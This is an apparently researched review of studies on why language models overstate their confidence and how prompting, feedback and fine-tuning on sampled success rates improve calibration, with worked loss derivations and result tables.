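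This explains why a model answers questions it is likely to get wrong, but not why it writes "90%" beside the answer. A model that guessed every time and labelled its guesses "10%" would get the same exam score. The explanation would cover the high percentages only if the confident tone of the answers carried over to them, which is plausible but remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it directly by training copies of one model with and without a penalty for wrong answers, then asking each copy how likely it is to be right.

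Better evidence supports the broader claim that training a text predictor to be a chatbot damages its calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six open models before and after this training, using the probability each model gave to every option on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The average calibration error was 0.06 before the training. Afterwards it was 0.19 with the same plain prompt and 0.22 with the usual chat format, so most of the increase came from the training and only a little from the format.

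When the researchers asked for written percentages instead, the estimates were bad even before chat training, with an average error of 0.39. Chat training made these estimates worse too, with an average error of 0.61 in the chat format. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible, because chat training usually combines examples of good replies with RLHF, and either could make a model sound surer than it should.

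### Missing records of past results

A model cannot learn its own success rate from its pretraining text, because that text was written before the model existed. Unless it is given its results later, it has to base its estimates on other evidence, such as how hard a question looks. If this is why prompted estimates fail, showing a model its results should improve them.

Barkan's experiment tested this with coding contracts that earned a dollar for a success and lost a dollar for a failure. The researchers used the 271 BigCodeBench tasks that every model had solved and the 193 that every model had failed, adjusting the tasks slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Each of nine contracts could come from either group, giving 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and each model worked through all of them. A perfect forecaster would accept half the contracts and earn an average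 of 50 cents per offer.

The conversation included the earlier contracts, the model's code, and the result of every contract it had accepted. The prompt told the model to treat failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence. At the ninth offer, every model's average estimate was still above 50%. AUROC rose slightly for most models and fell for several of the smaller ones. Profits nevertheless rose strongly for GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models, because they accepted fewer contracts.

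Small changes in the estimates produced large changes in behaviour because most models required more than an even chance before accepting. Barkan and colleagues worked out what this implies about how much the models valued money. If u(w) is the value of having earned w dollars so far, a model at its cutoff probability c is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

c × u(w + 1) + (1 − c) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

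If losing a dollar matters as much as gaining one, the cutoff c is 0.5. A cutoff of 0.7 would mean that losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times as much as gaining one (0.7/0.3). The researchers found some aversion to risk in every model. However, the prompt also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which could raise the cutoff without any aversion to loss. The models' caution helped them because a high cutoff partly compensates for their inflated estimates.

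The experiment gives limited support to the missing-record explanation. Feedback changed some models' decisions, so the lack of it probably causes part of the problem. But feedback barely improved the models' ability to tell the two kinds of task apart, and it didn't eliminate overconfidence in any of them.

The feedback was also weak. A model saw at most eight results before its last decision, and an estimate of a 0.5 success rate from eight results has a standard error of about 0.18. It saw no results for contracts it declined, so a model that chose well would see a higher success rate than it would have had across all contracts. The twenty graded examples that Kadavath and colleagues put in their prompts improved calibration much more, though those models were judging finished answers.

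The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the problem. A task whose test rejects every correct solution would be among the 193 that all models failed. If 5% of the 1,140 tasks had this fault, those 57 tasks would make up about 30% of the 193. A model that was sure of success on the faulty tasks, and right about all the others, would give an average estimate of 0.65 instead of 0.5.

### Answers presented as the model's own

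A model may also rate an answer too highly because the conversation presents it as the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measures this bias with MMLU questions. The researchers placed each of the four options either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct.

Across the six open models, the average written percentage was 18 points higher when the answer appeared in the model's reply. The difference was under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B. It was 11 points for GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study. On questions without listed options, the average difference was 10 points for school mathematics and 8 for TruthfulQA.

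This is good causal evidence, because the answer was the same in both versions and no grader could affect the difference. The improvement in calibration is harder to interpret. Three of the four options for each question were wrong, so almost any change that lowered the percentages would have reduced the average error. The models were also still overconfident when the answer appeared in the user's message. Only one option can be correct, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

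A model's bias toward its own answers cannot explain overconfidence before a task, when there is no answer to favour. It also doesn't fit the high estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected after the task, because they presented the solution to the reviewing agent as another agent's work. In a smaller test with 25 cases, GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 74% for its own solutions and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini 3 Pro also rated GPT's solutions higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. GPT solved more of the tasks in the main experiment, so both models may have rated its solutions higher because they were better.

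In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested the related idea that producing an answer raises the estimate. They gave models from 2024 ten questions at a time. In one version, the model answered all ten and then estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it estimated how many it could get right, but didn't answer any. On expert-level chemistry questions, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.306 in the first version and 0.161 in the second. Claude 3 Sonnet's errors were 0.528 and 0.217.

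Estimating without answering mainly lowered the models' estimates, which helps on hard questions and can hurt on easy ones. Llama 3 70B answered about 90% of college biology questions correctly, and its calibration error on them rose from 0.050 to 0.171 when it estimated without answering. This is consistent with Kale's finding that estimates are usually better after answering, because answering can raise estimates overall and still help a model tell which questions it got right. The two measures aren't interchangeable here, because Xu and colleagues scored groups of ten questions and Kale scored questions one by one.

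### From internal evidence to a written number

The remaining explanation is that a model has useful evidence about its chances of success but expresses it badly as a percentage. Xu and colleagues found that models' stated estimates change with cues that have no bearing on accuracy. Models gave higher estimates when told to answer as an expert than as a layperson, although accuracy was similar. The race, gender and age of an assigned character also changed the estimates. When models give an estimate, they therefore seem to be at least partly imitating how a certain kind of person would talk.

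*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compares the confidence ratings that models wrote with the probabilities they gave to their answers, after a correction fitted on separate questions. In GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, the written ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4. This supports the idea that written ratings leave out some of the evidence the models have.

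The written rating still helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the answer probabilities. In Gemma, they also changed the internal activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text, along a direction associated with high or low confidence. Strong changes towards low confidence made the model decline 66.5% of questions, and strong changes towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. The activations therefore contain a signal that influences whether the model answers, but this doesn't show that the signal is accurate.

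Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether models detect errors internally without reporting them. They gave small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) arithmetic problems of two to four steps and secretly replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise the altered problems, and its AUROC was about 0.99 in every model. When the models had to state their confidence in a fixed format, they almost always gave one of two values, and they were wrong about equally often at both.

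The experiment does not show that the models knew they would fail and didn't say so, although the title suggests it. When Goel and colleagues used the same probe to predict whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. The probe could detect from the activations that something earlier in the problem was wrong, but not whether the model would recover. Removing the planted error didn't noticeably improve accuracy either. In their standard mode, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems, so they often failed for other reasons.

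The probe was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had trained it to find planted errors, not to predict wrong answers. A probe trained to predict correctness could do better, and the Gemma experiment gives some idea of how much. The model's activations just before it answered accounted for 39% of the variation in its written confidence and 58% of the variation in its corrected answer probabilities. The activations contained nearly all the information that the two measures shared, so both measures seemed to partly reflect the same internal state.

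Yet those activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of the answer probabilities. For this model, on difficult factual questions, the activations contained little information about which answers were right, so a better way of converting them into a percentage would have helped only a little.

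## The case for fine-tuning on sampled success rates

A prompt can only draw on what a model already computes about its chances of success, and for some models that isn't much. Supervised fine-tuning, further training on example inputs paired with the desired outputs, can change what the model computes. Whether a model can answer a given question is an empirical fact, so developers can find out by letting the model try, then train it on the results.

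Human writing is a poor substitute for the model's own results, because people and models find different things hard. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse on arithmetic questions such as 2 × 3 × 7. A model that copied the doubts people express would underestimate its success rate on security questions and overestimate it on arithmetic.

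Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because it treats each response separately. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's description of itself has to agree with its behaviour on many other inputs. "I would get this right seven times in ten" is a claim about ten other responses, so nobody can check it from the sentence alone. A sampled success rate combines those responses into a single label, which supervised training can use like any other.

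### The P(IK) recipe

Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict P(IK), the model's success rate on a question, before proposing an answer. They started with questions whose answers a program can check. This excludes much of what people ask models for, such as advice or essays. They chose TriviaQA because it has a large training set.

The questions need to vary in difficulty for the model being trained. Lin and colleagues stopped testing smaller models on their arithmetic problems because the models failed so often that estimating 0% for every question would have been reasonably calibrated. The questions should also be new to the model, because it will succeed more often on questions it has memorised than on new ones of the same kind. Developers can rarely be sure that questions are new, since pretraining data is vast and often secret.

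For each question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from the model at temperature 1 and used a program to compare each answer with the reference. If 20 of the 30 were correct, for example, the question went into the training set 30 times, 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". The training set did not include the answers, so the model had to make its prediction from the question alone.

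To get a number out of the model, the researchers added a value head, a small output layer separate from the one that predicts the next token. The head multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a single number z. It then converts z to a probability:

f = 1/(1 + e^−z).

During training, the researchers used the head's output only at the last token of the input, after the model had processed the whole question but before it wrote any of its answer. A new head has arbitrary weights, so its first estimates are meaningless. They trained the head together with all the model's other weights.

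Models train on batches of examples, adjusting their weights after each batch. Kadavath and colleagues used batches of 7,680 examples, equivalent to 256 questions with 30 copies each. They found large batches important because the labels are noisy. If a batch had only one copy of a question, it might raise the model's estimate for that question, and the next batch might lower it again.

Finally, they tested the model on trivia questions it had not trained on, comparing its estimates with the share of sampled answers that were correct. The largest models were very well calibrated on these questions. The test is informative only if the held-out questions are really different from the training questions. Li and colleagues, who ran the experiment on medical diagnosis, kept all versions of a case together in either the training set or the test set. Yax and colleagues were stricter and held out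 whole topics.

### Why the estimate settles on the success rate

Kadavath and colleagues trained with cross-entropy loss, which charges the model −log f for a copy labelled "I know" and −log(1 − f) for a copy labelled "I don't know". If k of the K answers were correct, the average loss over all copies of the question is

L(f) = −(k/K) log f − (1 − k/K) log(1 − f).

Its slope is

dL/df = (f − k/K) / (f(1 − f)).

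The denominator is always positive, so the loss falls as f increases towards k/K and rises beyond it. The loss is therefore lowest when f = k/K, the sampled success rate.

For 20 correct answers out of 30, the average loss, using natural logarithms, is about 0.64 at f = 2/3, 0.69 at f = 0.5 and 1.03 at f = 0.95. At f = 0.95, the loss is only 0.05 on each of the 20 "I know" copies but 3.00 on each of the other ten. Overconfidence greatly increases the loss because the training set includes the failures in their true proportion.

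Even the best estimate has a loss of 0.64 here, because the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. A developer therefore has to judge an estimator by how much its training loss exceeds the minimum, since the raw loss also depends on how many questions have success rates near one half. Li and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimates is at most half of this excess. An average loss within 0.01 of the minimum guarantees a mean squared error of at most 0.005, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07. The minimum depends on the true success rates, so developers can only estimate the excess.

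Yax and colleagues instead used squared error, (f − p)², with the exact success rate p available from multiple-choice questions. This loss also has its minimum at f = p, but the two losses correct a bad estimate at different speeds. Training changes f by changing z, and the slope with respect to z is f − p for cross-entropy and 2(f − p)f(1 − f) for squared error. If the model estimates 0.99 on a question with a success rate of 0.1, the slope is 0.89 for cross-entropy, about fifty times the slope of about 0.018 for squared error.

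### One graded answer or thirty

The same slope makes it possible to work out what repeated sampling contributes. Suppose the developer collects a single answer to each question and labels it y, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The slope is then f − y. Since y equals 1 with probability p, the average slope is

p(f − 1) + (1 − p)f = f − p,

exactly as if the developer had known the true success rate. One graded answer therefore has the same target on average as thirty. It is much noisier, though. At p = 2/3, a single label strays from p by about 0.47 on average (its standard deviation), while the mean of 30 labels strays by about 0.09.

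That doesn't make thirty answers the better purchase. Suppose a developer can afford B answers and collects K for each of B/K questions. The variance of the average slope is then

(K × V + N)/B,

where V is the variance of f − p from one question to the next and N is the average of p(1 − p). This is smallest at K = 1. If new questions cost nothing, the developer should ask a new question each time instead of repeating an old one. Repeated sampling makes sense when questions with reliable answers are scarce, or when processing another question in training costs more than generating more answers.

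Sampling several answers to each question also limits the harm from memorisation. With only one answer per question, a large model that goes through the data several times can memorise that it failed a question and estimate 0 for it, even if it would have succeeded on most other attempts. With thirty answers, the worst it can memorise is k/K, the fraction it got right, which is close to the true rate. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on right-or-wrong labels for comparison, and on one of two test sets its estimates were worse than those trained on success rates. They thought this was probably because overfitting was harder to avoid with right-or-wrong labels.

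Published methods use very different amounts of training data and computing time. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one answer to each of 2,000 questions, and it performed well. They compare this with two earlier methods: LACIE, which uses ten answers to each of 10,000 questions, and SaySelf, which uses a hundred answers to each of 90,000. Training took 4, 26 and 120 minutes respectively on the same four graphics processors. The three methods also use different labels and losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, but it does show that a useful estimator can be trained with little data and computing time.

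### Training a model to write its confidence

A value head requires access to the model's activations, and its output doesn't appear in a conversation. Lin and colleagues avoided both problems by training GPT-3 to express its confidence in words, which no one had done before as far as they knew. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which takes pairs of texts.

The researchers took their questions from 21 kinds of arithmetic task, which they divided into narrower types by number of digits and number format. For training they used tasks such as addition, subtraction and rounding. GPT-3 answered 100 questions of each type, each question once, and the researchers used the share it got right as the label for all 100. They then gave the model each question with its own answer, such as "877 + 47" and "924", and trained it to continue with the label as its confidence, 59% in this example.

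The label describes a type of question, and an individual question can be much easier than the rest of its type. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method might give "10 × 10 = 100" a low confidence because GPT-3 fails most multiplications of two-digit numbers. They also saw a symptom of this in training. After about 2,700 examples, the model's confidence kept moving closer to the labels but stopped getting better at predicting which individual answers were right, so they ended training there. Sampling K answers to the same question avoids the problem but takes K times as much computation.

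With 50 examples of this data in its prompt and no training, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned version. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 already represented features of the questions that predict its errors, and that it used the examples to identify which features were relevant. For a narrow set of tasks, a developer may therefore be able to put examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, although every request must include them.

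In another version of the experiment, GPT-3 chose one of five words instead of a percentage. The labels "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest" worked slightly less well than "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". This is less surprising given that the standard loss for training on text does not depend on what the labels mean.

That loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Suppose the label is "70%" and each percentage is one token. One model gives a probability of 0.2 to "70%" and 0.8 to "60%". Another gives 0.2 to "70%" and 0.8 to "10%". Both have a loss of −log 0.2, or 1.61, although the first model's usual answer is close and the second's is far too low. The loss doesn't depend on how close a wrong number is to the label, though a model can still learn the order of the numbers from other examples.

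Noisy labels can also make a model's written estimate wrong even when its token probabilities are right. Suppose a developer labels every correct answer "100%" and every wrong one "0%". For a question with a success rate of 2/3, the loss is smallest when the model gives "100%" a probability of 2/3. But if the model always writes its most likely token, it will write "100%" every time. Someone with access to the token probabilities could recover the correct estimate by averaging, since 2/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 0% is 67%. Lin and colleagues tried a similar average over GPT-3's five most likely tokens, and on one test set the average calibration error fell from 16.4 to 14.6 percentage points.

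ConfTuner changes the loss instead. The model writes an answer followed by a whole number i from 0 to N, which stands for a confidence of i/N. If the model gives probability qᵢ to each number, the loss is

Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)²,

where y is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score that the model would get on average if it drew its number at random from its own probabilities. For a true success rate p, the expected loss is

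Σ qᵢ (i/N − p)² + p(1 − p).

The expected loss for a number now increases with its distance from p. With p = 0.7, the model that splits its probability between 70% and 60% has an expected loss of 0.218, and the one that splits it between 70% and 10% has 0.498. The model's expected loss is a weighted average of the expected losses for the individual numbers, so it is smallest when all the probability is on the number closest to p. The written number alone then gives the right estimate, even though each training question has only a right-or-wrong label.

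This guarantee applies to the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. Li, Wu and colleagues trained several models on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, and tested them on other questions from it. The calibration error was 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B but 0.42 for Qwen2.5 7B, which remained badly overconfident. The researchers note that calibration also depends on the data, the model and the course of the training, none of which the proof covers.

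Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) keep the standard text loss but use coarser labels in *Uncertainty Distillation*. They sample 100 answers to each question, group those that differ only in punctuation or capitalization, and record how often each answer occurs. They then grade the answers and fit a curve that converts frequency to the probability of being correct, constrained only to never decrease. If answers that occur 90 times in 100 are right 70% of the time, a frequency of 0.9 becomes a probability of 0.7. They sort these probabilities into five equal ranges, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and train the model to write an answer followed by the matching phrase.

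With five ranges, a small difference in probability is less likely to change the label. For example, 0.65 and 0.75 both become "high confidence". But 0.79 and 0.81 still get different labels, and when the label is "high confidence", the loss still penalises "medium" and "very low" equally.

The larger weakness is that the label reflects only how consistent the model's outputs are, because the curve is the same for every question. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, this method can train it to give that answer with high confidence, whereas a sampled success rate would label that question 0.

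Converting frequencies to probabilities still makes a large difference. For Llama 3.2 3B on questions about social situations, Hager and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.784 when they used a curve for this conversion and 0.680 when they did not. The curve changes which answers share a confidence phrase, and so which answers the model learns to tell apart, even though a curve that never goes down cannot reverse the order of two answers.

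### Choosing the output, the weights and the timing

Researchers have not settled whether a value head (an added output layer) or a written number works better. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training a model to write its estimate as 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. They hoped this model would do better on new kinds of question when given a few examples, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the value head. Yax and colleagues cite them as having shown that a value head works better than written numbers, which goes further than what Kadavath and colleagues reported.

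Li, Wu and colleagues found the opposite in a direct comparison. Averaged over five sets of questions, ConfTuner's written numbers had an AUROC of 0.674, compared with 0.656 for the better of two added output layers. But the researchers trained only the added layers in those versions, while ConfTuner adjusted weights inside the model. Kadavath and colleagues, and Yax and colleagues, trained both the added layer and the model beneath it. The result therefore favours training inside the model, but doesn't show that written numbers are better.

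Li and colleagues prompt the model to choose between "A", to answer now, and "S", to seek more information. Their estimate comes from a third kind of output, the probability of "A" relative to "S". This requires no new layer, and the model gives a meaningful starting value before fine-tuning. It also avoids an ambiguity in written confidence. If a model writes "80%" but gave that token a probability of 0.3, it's unclear which number to treat as its confidence.

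Most of the later methods train far fewer weights than Kadavath and colleagues did. They use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, A and B, and uses W + BA in place of W. If the thin matrices are 8 numbers wide, as in ConfTuner, they contain 65,536 weights together, compared with 16.8 million in W.

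The correction can also be removed, which is useful because the labels describe the model as it was before training. Yax and colleagues found that their models could no longer answer questions with the correction in place. A developer can switch it off to get an answer and on to get an estimate, but the model must then process the question twice. Similarly, in *Introducing ASPIRE for selective prediction in LLMs*, Chen and Yoon (2024) trained one set of added weights to answer questions and another to judge the answers. They kept the first set fixed while training the second, so learning to judge could not change the answers.

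ConfTuner uses the same weights for the answer and the confidence, so the training can change the answers and may make them worse. With Llama, the training also sometimes made the model leave out the confidence number or repeat itself. Li, Wu and colleagues reduced this by adding the ordinary text loss to their own loss.

The label also has to match the timing of the estimate. It should be the success rate if the estimator runs before the model answers, and whether the given answer was correct if the estimator sees that answer.

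Li, Wu and colleagues asked their trained Llama model to write its confidence before its answer instead of after. The average AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.643, and the average calibration error rose from 0.108 to 0.177. Part of the difference may be because they had trained the model to answer first.

The table compares the main designs.

| | Label | Answers per question | Form of the estimate | Timing |
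|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Success rate on the type of question | 1 | Written number or word | After the answer |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Sampled success rate | 30 | Value head | Before |
| Hager and colleagues | Frequency of the answer, converted to a probability | 100 | One of five phrases | After |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | Right or wrong | 1 | Written number | After |
| Yax and colleagues | Exact probability of the correct option | None | Added output layer | Before |
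| Li and colleagues | Sampled success rate | Several | Probability of "A" relative to "S" | Before |

### Errors and costs in the labels

Even a perfectly trained estimator reproduces the flaws in its labels. One flaw is that lucky guesses count as knowledge. A model that picks whole numbers from 1 to 100 at random when asked for a composite number would earn a label of about 0.74, whether or not it knows what "composite" means. A faulty mathematical argument that ends in the right number also counts as knowledge, because Kadavath and colleagues graded only the final number.

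Multiple-choice questions allow a rough correction. Suppose that a model recalls the answer with probability r and otherwise guesses evenly among M options. Its success rate is then

p = r + (1 − r)/M.

With four options and a success rate of 0.4, r is only 0.2. When answers are free text, nobody knows how many plausible guesses there are, so we can't make this correction.

The model also learns the grader's mistakes. If the grader rejects a share a of correct answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, the label settles on

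p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

instead of p. With p = 0.9, a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, that is 0.815. Taking more samples only brings the label closer to the wrong value. Chen and Yoon graded answers with Rouge-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1873" shares seven of its eight words with the same sentence ending in 1783, so a lenient threshold would accept the wrong date.

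Sometimes the reference answer is open to dispute. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark on social bias, in which a straight man spends a long time trying on clothes while a gay man watches. When asked who was uninterested in fashion, the model answered "not enough information" all five times. The reference answer is the gay man, so the model's sampled success rate is 0. Someone could reasonably agree with the model, since watching doesn't prove a lack of interest. Training on such labels teaches a model to predict when it will disagree with the people who wrote the answers.

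Labels also go out of date. Li and colleagues stress that their estimates are calibrated to one fixed way of answering, which includes the model and its prompt. If an update raised a model's average success rate from 0.5 to 0.8, a previously accurate estimator would be too low by 0.3 on average. The developer would have to sample and grade new answers, then retrain the estimator. For 2,000 trivia questions with 30 short answers each, that means sampling and grading 60,000 answers, which is a modest amount of work.

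Sampling repeated attempts is expensive for long tasks that a model carries out as an agent. Thirty attempts at each of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified would come to 15,000 runs. If each run cost a dollar and took twenty minutes, the labels would cost $15,000 and take 5,000 hours of computing, and the developer would have to pay again for the next version of the model. A single attempt at each task would cost only $500, but it would yield 500 right-or-wrong labels, a quarter of the number that Li, Wu and colleagues used for short-answer questions.

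## How much fine-tuning gains over prompting

Sampling and grading thousands of answers to fine-tune a model is worthwhile only if the trained estimates are clearly better than prompted ones. When Yax and colleagues asked ten open models to estimate their success rate as a percentage, the estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with the models' true accuracy. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.73.

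### From a written percentage to an added output layer

The researchers used five sets of multiple-choice questions. Two came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and two were arithmetic; each pair had one set with four options per question and one with ten. The fifth set had medical questions with four options. The researchers held out whole topics for testing, so models trained on biology, law and nine other MMLU-Pro categories were tested on computer science, history and philosophy. A search program chose topics that kept each model's accuracy similar in training and testing, because much easier or harder test questions would have made the comparison less clear.

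The two correlations are averages over all models and test sets, and the estimates improved for every model on every test set. The size of the improvement depended on the subject. In one training run, for example, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates after training had a correlation of 0.81 with its accuracy on medical questions and 0.99 on arithmetic.

These correlations are higher than they would be if the researchers had graded sampled answers, because their target was the exact probability of the correct option, which involves no luck. If a forecast has a correlation of r with the true success rates, its expected correlation with the share correct among K samples is roughly

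r × √(S/(S + N/K)),

where S is the variance of the success rates across questions and N is the average of p(1 − p). Suppose the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that S is 1/12 and N is 1/6. A correlation of 0.73 with the true rates then becomes 0.71 with thirty samples per question, 0.67 with ten and only 0.42 with one. A study that graded a single answer per question could therefore report a much lower correlation for equally good estimates.

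Yax and colleagues point out that their comparison changed both the model's training and the way they obtained the estimate. The prompted model wrote its estimate as a number, while the trained model's estimate came from an added output layer. An untrained output layer would not have given a useful baseline. Some of the gain may come from reading the model's activations directly, which avoids any information lost when the model writes a percentage. Training an output layer on the unchanged model would have helped separate this effect from that of fine-tuning.

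The prompted baseline was also weak. Eight of the ten models were chat-trained, but the researchers gave them plain text without the usual chat format. They read only the first five tokens of each reply and discarded any reply that didn't contain exactly one percentage. The correlation of 0.04 describes small models under this prompt and is little evidence about larger models such as Claude Sonnet 5, whose written estimates ranked its trivia answers well in the experiment by Meyer and colleagues.

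### Written confidence before and after training

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to write an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, using the same format before and after fine-tuning. Any improvement therefore came from the training and not from a change in how the estimate was obtained.

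Like Hager and colleagues, they made their labels by converting the agreement among sampled answers into a probability of being correct. They sampled ten answers per question, and if eight agreed on an MMLU-Pro question, the label might be only 0.35. They added random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction to the labels to keep the model from memorising a small set of values, then trained it to write the most common answer followed by the label.

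The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on questions from MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. None of the test questions appeared in training, and the last three sets also cover subjects that the training did not. MetaMedQA consists of medical cases, and LegalBench tests legal reasoning.

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
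|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The model ranked its answers better on all six sets, although the gain on LegalBench could be due to chance. Its accuracy barely changed, so the improvement didn't come from getting different questions right. Llama 3.1 70B showed a broadly similar pattern.

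The drop in calibration error on the first three sets is harder to interpret because the researchers made these sets unusually difficult. The models often gave the same answer all ten times, and the researchers removed many of those questions to balance the data. This left a larger share of questions on which the model was inconsistent and usually wrong, while its written confidence still clustered between 0.85 and 0.95. Confidence can't exceed 1, so an overconfident model with a calibration error of 0.75 on GSM8K got at most about a quarter of the questions right. The researchers tested every question in TruthfulQA and MetaMedQA, and the initial errors there were much smaller, which left less room for improvement.

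Training on such difficult questions may also explain why calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. A model that has learned to state low confidence could be too cautious on questions with only two options, where guessing succeeds half the time. But the researchers do not mark that change as statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

### Rating one question and comparing two

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether training on one kind of confidence judgement improves another. In the second task, the model received two questions, chose which one it was more likely to answer correctly, and then answered both. If the model uses the same internal estimate to rate single questions and to compare pairs, training on one task should improve performance on the other.

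Training the model on one form of self-assessment mostly didn't improve the other. After training only on comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for single-question ratings fell from 0.67 to 0.63 on TruthfulQA and from 0.71 to 0.69 on MetaMedQA, and stayed at 0.58 on LegalBench. Training only on single-question ratings didn't help the model pick the question on which its sampled answers were more consistent. But on MetaMedQA pairs where the model went on to answer exactly one question correctly, it picked that question 74% of the time, up from 66%. This improvement was statistically significant, although the researchers describe the transfer as absent in both directions.

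Across the three new subjects, training on both ratings and comparisons, rather than ratings alone, raised the AUROC of single-question ratings from 0.73 to 0.76 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.70 to 0.74 for Llama. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the combination encourages a shared representation of uncertainty. But it also gives the model more varied examples, and possibly more of them, so the improvement doesn't establish that such a representation exists. Llama's comparisons were slightly worse after combined training than after training on comparisons alone.

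Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1-mini's single-question ratings on GSM8K had an AUROC of only 0.53. But when it compared its chances on two problems and got exactly one right, it had picked that one 75% of the time, which is close to the 0.77 AUROC that the ratings reached after fine-tuning. The comparisons were somewhat easier because the researchers used only pairs whose sampled answers differed in consistency. Even so, the model seems to have had information about its chances on these problems that its ratings didn't reflect. Comparing didn't always work better. On TruthfulQA, the model picked the question it got right only 47% of the time, while its single-question ratings had an AUROC of 0.67.

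### Past results in the prompt

A developer who has graded the model's answers can also put a summary of the results in the prompt. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares such a summary, called a report card, with fine-tuning. The aim was to get small models, such as those that run on a phone, to recognise requests that a larger model should handle.

The researchers gave eleven models questions from five datasets: medical exams, factual trivia, competition mathematics, scientific programming and MMLU-Pro. Before answering, each model had to predict in one word whether another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, would grade its answer "great", "ok" or "bad". Its score was the share of grades it predicted correctly. Each model was therefore predicting the outcome of one attempt rather than its success rate.

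The report card listed the model's most common grade on each dataset and in each MMLU-Pro subject, with a short description of the skills involved. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained four small models to answer the original prediction prompts with the grade they had actually received. The table gives the average change in prediction accuracy, in percentage points, compared with asking without a report card.

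| | Report card | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | −10 | −2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +55 | +52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +7 | +24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | +7 |

The headline gains of 55% and 52% both come from Llama 3.2 1B. The average gain across all four models was 13 points with the report card and 20 with fine-tuning. For the other three models, the report card made predictions 1 point worse on average, and fine-tuning made them about 10 points better.

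A report card helped Llama 3.2 1B so much because the model's most common grade was "bad" on four of the five datasets and in every MMLU-Pro subject. On competition mathematics, the card raised its accuracy at predicting its own grades by 91 points, so it can have predicted at most 9% of them correctly without the card. To predict these grades, it mainly needed the information that its answers were nearly always bad, which one sentence in the prompt could supply.

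A report card distinguishes questions only by dataset and subject. If giving the model one works as well as training, the training may have taught it little more than its usual accuracy on each kind of question. This would fit the idea that prompted estimates fail partly because models lack a record of their past results. It would also fit Lin and colleagues' success with examples in GPT-3's prompt.

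But a forecaster can score well on accuracy by knowing only a model's average grades. If 90% of the model's answers are bad, predicting "bad" every time is right 90% of the time, even though it doesn't identify any of the better answers. A fine-tuned model that identified some of them would gain at most another 10 percentage points. To test whether training teaches more than average grades, researchers would need to measure AUROC among questions from one subject, where a forecaster that predicts the subject's average grade for every question scores 0.5.

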